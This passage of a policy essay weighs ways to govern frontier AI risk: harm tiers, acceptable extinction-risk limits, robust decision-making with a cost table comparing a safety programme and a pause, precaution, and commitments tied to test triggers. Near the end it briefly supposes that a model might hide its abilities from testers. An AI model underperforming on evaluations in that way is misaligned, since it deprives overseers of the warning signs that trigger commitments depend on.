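The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests that regulators could sort AI systems into tiers by their expected harm, with specific safeguards for each tier. It argues that defining an "unacceptable" level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. But tiers based on expected harm would put some very different systems together. A 1% chance of killing 5,000 people and a 1 in 166 million chance of killing everyone both amount to 50 expected deaths. A regulator who wanted to be stricter about extinction would need a separate limit for it.

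Suppose a government adopted the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for extinction from AI, and companies around the world released 20 frontier models a year. If the limit were divided equally among them, each release could carry a risk of at most 1 in 200,000. A regulator relying on experience alone would need about 600,000 releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was that low. Aviation engineers avoid this problem by calculating the risk from the failure rates of components, but AI developers can't do that.

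*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes that companies first decide what probability of each level of harm is acceptable, then use those limits to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the EU's code, which also relies mainly on capabilities but doesn't require companies to state a maximum acceptable probability of harm.

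This would make a capability threshold easier to criticise. A company might argue that a model which helps novices make a virus raises the annual risk of an epidemic by one percentage point, that its safeguards remove 90% of that increase, and that the remaining 0.1 points is acceptable. Critics could then challenge each number. If the company says only that its safeguards are "appropriate", critics can't tell whether they disagree with it about the danger, the safeguards or how much risk is acceptable.

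### Policies that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction probabilities are too unreliable to use, so they recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Better cybersecurity for hospitals is an obvious candidate, since criminals already hack them. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help prevent bioterrorism even by people who had never used AI. A minister can defend these measures to people whose estimates of extinction risk differ a thousandfold.

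Researchers at RAND developed a more systematic version of this idea, called robust decision-making, for problems such as water supply and climate change. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures, often thousands, without first agreeing on how likely each future is. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails badly, revise the policy, and choose one that performs tolerably in most of the futures.

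A small example shows how this might work for AI. A $1 trillion safety programme removes a tenth of the extinction risk, and an immediate pause costs $50 trillion but removes half. At $1 million a life, their net benefits in trillions of dollars are:

| True risk of extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety programme | −0.9 | 7.3 | 40.5 | 165 |
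| Immediate pause | −49.6 | −8.5 | 157.5 | 780 |

The programme is the robust choice if the minister mainly wants to avoid a policy that costs far more than it is worth. It loses money only at the lowest risk in the table, where the loss is less than $1 trillion.

But a policy that is acceptable when the risk is low may be far too weak when the risk is high. If the true risk is 20%, the programme leaves a risk of 18%, or about 1.5 billion expected deaths, and the pause would have been worth $615 trillion more than the programme. Someone who worries most about falling far short of the best option would choose the pause, because it falls short by at most $49.6 trillion.

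So the minister still has to judge the probability even if she calls a policy "robust", but she can make this easier by asking only whether the expected risk is above about 1.5%. On these figures, the pause is better than the programme on average if it is. If she adopts only the measures that everyone supports, she is acting as though the risk is lower than that. If restrictions raise the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the table's figures for the pause's benefits are wrong.

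### Precaution

The UN's Rio Declaration of 1992 contains the best-known version of the precautionary principle. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Applied to AI, the principle implies that governments shouldn't wait for proof that extinction is possible before taking such measures. But it doesn't much help the minister choose between the programme and the pause, because the minister still has to know which measures are cost-effective.

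A stronger version requires developers to show that a technology is safe before using it. Regulators apply this rule to new medicines, which drug companies can test on a few thousand people. No developer can run a comparable trial to find out whether superintelligence kills everyone, so the strong version, taken literally, would ban it indefinitely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution can rule out every option, including doing nothing, because restrictions carry risks too.

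Samwald and colleagues give precaution a more limited role in the EU's code. When scientific data is too poor for a complete assessment, companies should consider where current trends in research and adoption are leading. This stops a company from ignoring a danger just because today's models don't pose it, but it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

### Commitments tied to triggers

People who disagree about the probability of a disaster may still agree on what to do if warning signs appear. In a 2023 paper on frontier AI safety, the UK government described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each, and being prepared to pause if the safeguards weren't in place. Sceptics give up little by accepting such a commitment because they don't expect anyone to reach the thresholds, while pessimists can accept it if they trust the tests to give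 enough warning.

In the example above, such a plan would have the government run the safety programme and spend another $1 trillion on tests and on preparing for a pause. If the tests show a risk of 5% or more, the government pauses, which halves the risk remaining after the programme. Suppose the tests never give a false alarm and, when the risk is high, they detect it and lead to a pause 90% of the time. The plan then loses only $1.9 trillion if the risk is 0.01%, and gains about $791 trillion if it is 20%, slightly more than pausing immediately would.

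The result depends heavily on the 90% chance that a high risk leads to a pause. If that chance is only 50%, the plan gains about $513 trillion at a 20% risk, far less than the immediate pause does. The plan's largest shortfall is smaller than the immediate pause's only if the chance is at least 81%.

Several things could keep the figure below that. Testers might fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model might hide them. The test might measure the wrong ability, as the test of troubleshooting virology experiments may have done. Even if the tests work, officials might hesitate to impose a pause that costs $50 trillion, or a company might rewrite its threshold as its models get close to it. A law that fixed the test and the response in advance would make such hesitation and rewriting less likely, but California, New York and the EU let companies choose their own thresholds.
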